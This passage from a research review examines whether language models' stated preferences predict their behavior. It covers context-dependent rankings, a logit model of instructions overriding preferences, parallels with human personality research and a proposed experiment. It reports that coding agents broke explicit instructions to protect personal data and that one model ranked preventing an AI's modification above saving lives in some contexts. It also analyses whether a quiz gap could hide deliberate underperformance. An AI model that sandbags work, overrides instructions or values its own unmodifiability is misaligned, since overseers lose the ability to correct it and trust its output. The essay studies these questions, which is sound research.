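Habits also explain some of the answers models give in forced choices. In *Mind the Gap*, models' stated values matched their choices in dilemmas much better when the models could decline to state a preference, so some of their forced answers apparently reflected little or no preference.

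However, habits of this kind can't explain why all five models in the study by Slama and colleagues refused donation advice more often for entities they ranked lower, or why steering Gemma changed which requests it refused. Preferring the first option, or the most respectable-sounding one, doesn't make a model refuse. A learned association between a charity and scandal could affect both the ranking and the refusals, but that would be more than a habit of answering preference questions.

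### Preferences that shift with the task

If preferences depend on context, a model should answer the same question differently in different kinds of work. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested this on five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked each pairwise question as part of a task to write a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. A neutral version contained only the question. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before picking an option.

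In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on questions such as which is more democratic or "has better vibes". Trhlik and colleagues then compared each model's choices on each question between every pair of contexts, and found significant differences in 37% of these 300 comparisons. The figure for Llama 3.3 70B alone was also 37%. For that model, rewording the question had a significant effect in only 10% of comparisons, and changing the temperature had one in 5%, about what chance would produce.

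In the other experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes involving human lives, money, animals, world events and the power or survival of AI systems. The overall order hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of the five contexts, although a given outcome did so between a given pair of contexts only 22% of the time. The outcomes included preventing a death in each of seven world regions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from being modified above six of these seven when it was writing a school essay, above two when it was writing a vlog script, and above none in the other three contexts.

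Exchange rates also varied across the five contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of this gap would appear even if context had no effect, because the highest of five noisy estimates will always exceed the lowest. The rates are also ratios of utilities, with "no change" set at zero, so they become extreme when an outcome's utility is close to zero. Still, the study is a good reason to report what the model was doing when it chose alongside any exchange rate between lives.

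The shifts were also systematic. All five models favored countries of the Global South more when writing vlog scripts, and countries of the Global North more when given only the question. The bare question that most researchers use is therefore just one context, and its results may not be typical of others.

This evidence supports the view that preferences between closely ranked options depend on context, but it doesn't easily explain the weakest results elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman promised models outcomes from the top and bottom thirds of their rankings, such as saving a thousand people or one. Trhlik and colleagues found that preferences between outcomes this far apart were stable, even when the model was in the middle of a writing task. So it is likely that the models still preferred saving the thousand when they began to write, and that this preference didn't affect the essay.

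Trhlik and colleagues also can't tell whether the context changed what a model prefers or only its guess about what the user wants. A model writing a Reddit post may pick the country that a typical Reddit user would pick, much as a novelist gives a character opinions that the novelist doesn't share. Either explanation leads to the same choices, and in both cases a ranking from neutral questions will predict the text of the post less well.

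### A motive that outweighs the preference

An example in logits, the logarithms of odds, shows how instructions can override a preference. Suppose a model prefers one option to another by 1.5 logits. If nothing else affects the choice, it picks the preferred option with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or 82%. Now suppose it has an equally strong preference against a cause, but the user asks for help with a task that benefits that cause, and the instructions add 6 logits in favor of complying. The preference reduces the total from 6 logits to 4.5, which lowers the compliance rate only from 99.8% to 98.9%.

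The preference is equally strong in both cases, changing the odds by a factor of about 4.5. But detecting it would take about 20 questions in the bare choice, whereas a comparison of compliance would need about 1,400 runs with a disliked cause and as many with a neutral one. A researcher who ran 100 of each would probably conclude that the preference had no effect.

When a model answers with a single token, adding logits has a basis in how the model selects its answer. According to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the selection rule is exactly what economists call conditional logit, with the model's raw scores for the options as their utilities. No single token decides whether a model does its best on a long task, so the numbers are only an illustration in that case.

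The tiny differences in the quiz are compatible with a strong preference. If a model that answers 89.5% of questions correctly when it tries complied slightly less often, as in the example, and guessed whenever it didn't comply, its accuracy would fall by about 0.3 percentage points. If it deliberately gave the wrong answer instead, the drop would be about 0.7 points. The actual gap for Model C was 0.6 points. This isn't evidence of sabotage, because the example's figures of 1.5 and 6 are invented, but it means that a small gap alone can't rule out override.

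Override can't easily explain Model D's reversed result on the quiz. Models wrote worse for harmful causes, and coding agents broke explicit instructions in order to protect personal data. Both results are compatible with override if the models' aversion to harm is much stronger than their liking for pandas or charities. Override would then predict that weak preferences affect only open choices, while strong ones also affect work that a user has clearly asked for.

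An overridden preference and a context-bound one both lead to strong effects on advice and weak effects on effort, but they should respond differently when only the instructions change. If the instructions in the example contributed only 2 logits, the dislike would noticeably lower compliance, from 88% to 62%. A preference that doesn't apply to the task would still have no effect. In the evidence reviewed here, nobody has varied the strength of the instructions while measuring the effect of a preference.

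### Irrelevant behavior, beliefs and skill

Some researchers may have been looking for preferences in behavior that has little to do with them. For example, it's not obvious why a love of pandas would change a model's answer when it adds three numbers. Researchers could check a test for this problem by giving it to people. If people who care deeply about a charity also do no better on a quiz that raises money for it, researchers can't use the quiz to distinguish a model that has a preference from one that doesn't. Nobody made this comparison for the quiz or the writing competition.

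Irrelevance is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the writing tasks, though, because harmful causes did affect the writing.

Beliefs are a complication, but attempts to account for them have had mixed results. In the games that Abels and colleagues studied, the gap between the economic tests and the models' play remained even in final rounds, when there were no later rounds to plan for. In the medical study, telling models the true probability of illness changed their priorities as well as their beliefs.

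In the writing competition, the entry written for the preferred outcome should win about half the time if helpfulness overrides the preference, if the preference gives the model no reason to write better, or if the model doubts that the sponsor exists. Zhou and Ackerman found that it won 51.2% of the time, so we can't tell from this result which explanation is right.

### Traits and situations in people

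Psychologists faced a similar puzzle after Walter Mischel's 1968 review of personality scores. One answer was that the behavior in question was too noisy. According to *Change is Hard* (2026), a study of how players behave across games, Seymour Epstein found that people were far more consistent when he averaged their behavior over many occasions. For example, if a person's talkativeness on one day correlates at 0.2 with their talkativeness on another, the averages of two separate sets of 25 days will correlate at 0.86.

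Another answer, from Mischel and his colleague Yuichi Shoda, is that people are consistent in how they respond to particular situations. They described this consistency with "if–then" profiles. Two children might be equally aggressive on average, but one lashes out when teased by peers and the other when scolded by adults. A questionnaire that asks how aggressive each child is will miss the difference, although both are quite predictable. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) proposes the same approach for language models, by designing specific situations and recording how a model responds to each.

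*Personas Are Not People* (2026) puts the idea into a formula:

behavior = stable level + response to the situation + noise

It cites a study of Reddit users in which 72% to 74% of the variation in traits was within the same person from one moment to another, though that figure includes measurement noise. Language models that imitated people from a persona description failed to reproduce these changes across situations.

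There is a reasonable case for describing models this way. Trhlik and colleagues found that a given context shifted preferences in the same direction each time it came up. Song and colleagues recorded agents' habits on everyday tasks and could recognize a model from its behavior on a different set of tasks. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) also reports answer profiles that are specific to each model but depend on context.

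The main objection is that every model has an if–then profile almost by definition, because the same model given the same prompt and settings will produce the same replies with the same probabilities. The profile is useful only if it is simple enough to predict situations that nobody has tested. In people, it is also supposed to distinguish one individual from another. But the shift towards the Global South in vlog scripts appeared in all five models, so it may reflect how people talk in vlogs rather than anything about a particular model.

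Situations also affect models more deeply than they affect people. A person keeps the same memories and loyalties when walking into a meeting, but one sentence in a prompt can change a model's role, employer and apparent past. The human theory assumes that a person can be separated from the situation, and this separation is therefore much harder to make for a model.

### Preferences made on the spot

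Another line of human research questions whether people have settled preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies this research to the people whose judgments developers use to train models. It describes the psychologist Paul Slovic's 1995 argument that people often construct a preference when asked for it, from whatever considerations come to mind. The classic evidence is the preference reversal, which Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein demonstrated in 1971. Many people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet. They pay more attention to the size of the prize when pricing the bets and to the odds when choosing between them.

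The idea that preferences are tied to their context seems to fit language models, since they generate each answer from the prompt and don't need to look up a stored ranking. It would explain why multiple-choice questions and open requests bring out different values in the same model, and it implies that neither ranking is the true one.

But a constructed preference can still be reliable. Slama and colleagues got nearly the same order of entities from pairwise choices as from direct ranking, so the models must have used much the same considerations for those entities both times.

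*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* also distinguishes constructed preferences from two kinds of answers that look similar in the data. A person may have no attitude and answer anyway, or may respond to the wording or order of the options. Language models do both, for example when they pick whichever option comes first. These answers aren't constructed preferences, because they don't come from considering the options themselves.

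### When "context-bound" explains too much

Calling a preference context-bound can explain away almost any failed prediction. If a ranking predicts a model's advice but not its essays, we can say the preference applies only to advice. If it predicts advice about charities but not about museums, we can narrow the preference to advice about charities. Eventually every prompt is its own context, and the "preference" is only a record of what the model did. The models that Gu and colleagues tested sometimes chose differently when a character's name changed from Peter to Kate. Saying that their choices depend on gender is more informative than saying that dating as Peter and dating as Kate are different contexts.

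To avoid this, researchers have to say where a context begins and ends before they see the results. For example, they might claim that a model favors charity A whenever a user asks where to send money. The claim implies that the model will also favor A when the user writes in Spanish, has euros to give or asks on behalf of a company. If it doesn't, the claim is wrong. The evidence for a context-bound preference is good if a few broad contexts correctly predict dozens of new cases, but not if each old case needs its own narrow context.

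Kocielnik and colleagues haven't quite met this standard yet. They conclude that self-reports predict behavior across sessions only when something outside the conversation, such as training, anchors the behavior. The idea is plausible, but they decided which behaviors were anchored by looking at the same four tasks the idea is meant to explain. They could test it by measuring how repeatable several new behaviors are, then predicting which ones will stay linked to self-reports across sessions.

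The claim that helpfulness overrode a preference can become an excuse just as easily. It can explain any result if researchers infer how strong helpfulness was from whether the model acted on its preference. The explanation is informative only if they estimate the strength of the instructions separately, for instance from how often the model follows them when it has no preference about the outcome.

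### An experiment that could separate the explanations

No existing study can tell all five explanations apart, but most of the necessary methods already exist. Suppose researchers start with 40 causes, including some that the model strongly dislikes. They measure its preferences twice, in separate sessions, and fit a utility to each cause. They then observe the model in fresh conversations, in situations that differ more and more from the original questions:

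- A donor asks which of two causes to support.
- A donor asks for ideas without naming any cause.
- A charity asks for a grant abstract about its own cause.
- A user asks for an essay on an unrelated subject, and a prize for the cause depends on its quality.
- An organization that works for the cause asks an agent to repair its software.

People who don't know the results would rate how similar each situation is to the original questions, so that nobody can change which situations count as similar afterwards. The researchers would measure each behavior repeatedly to see how reliable it is, and therefore how high a correlation is possible. For some tasks, they would vary the instructions from a loose suggestion to a strict order. They would also check whether another model's ranking predicts the behavior just as well.

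Every situation also needs a control that is known to work, such as Zhou and Ackerman's plea for effort. The experiment also has to be large enough to detect small effects. Researchers need about 800 writing comparisons, not counting ties, to detect that the preferred cause wins 55% of them. To detect a 52% win rate, they need about 4,900, which is more than Zhou and Ackerman had across all their models.

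These steps would still show only correlations, so researchers also need to change the preference directly and see whether the behavior changes too. Slama and colleagues suggest doing this by steering a model's internal activity. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) show how this might work for character traits. They compared a small model's activity as it read opposite reactions to the same situation, such as a careful one and a careless one. For each of the Big Five traits, they found an internal feature that was much more active for one kind of reaction. The feature for conscientiousness was active in 347 of 500 conscientious reactions and 31 of 500 careless ones, and the gap was just as wide after they reworded the text.

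Strengthening or weakening these features changed the model's advice in a separate set of situations, in both directions. It also improved the model's results on some tests of social ability and worsened them on others. Prompts that told models to be agreeable had much less effect on behavior. However, the study covers one model with 8 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues picked the features partly because steering them had worked in earlier trials.

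The table shows what each explanation would lead us to expect.

| Explanation | Less similar situations | Looser instructions | Direct change to the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer habits | Link disappears once the format changes | No effect | Not possible, since only habits would change |
| Context-bound preference | Link fades, at similar points in repeated tests | Little effect | Behavior changes in some contexts only |
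| Stronger motive | Link depends on the instructions more than on similarity | Link returns | Small effect under strict orders, larger under loose ones |
| Irrelevant behavior | No link for that behavior | No effect | No effect, although the plea for effort works |
| Beliefs and skill | Link is weak where the model has doubts or lacks ability | Little effect | Effect appears once the model believes the promise and can do better |

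The last column is the hardest to interpret because steering Gemma changed its general willingness to comply with requests. An agent may therefore work harder after steering without caring more about the cause. To tell the difference, the researchers would have to steer the model towards one cause and check that its work for the others stays the same. Adding random changes of the same size would show whether any disturbance has a similar effect.

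Companies rarely give outsiders access to the internal activity of their strongest models, so outside researchers would have to retrain those models instead, if the company allows it. Changing a preference this way may not be easy. When Song and colleagues trained a model on another model's task logs, the trained model kept much of its original behavior. Researchers would therefore have to measure the preference again after retraining, before they test the behavior. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether the retraining had failed to change the preference or the preference had no effect on behavior.
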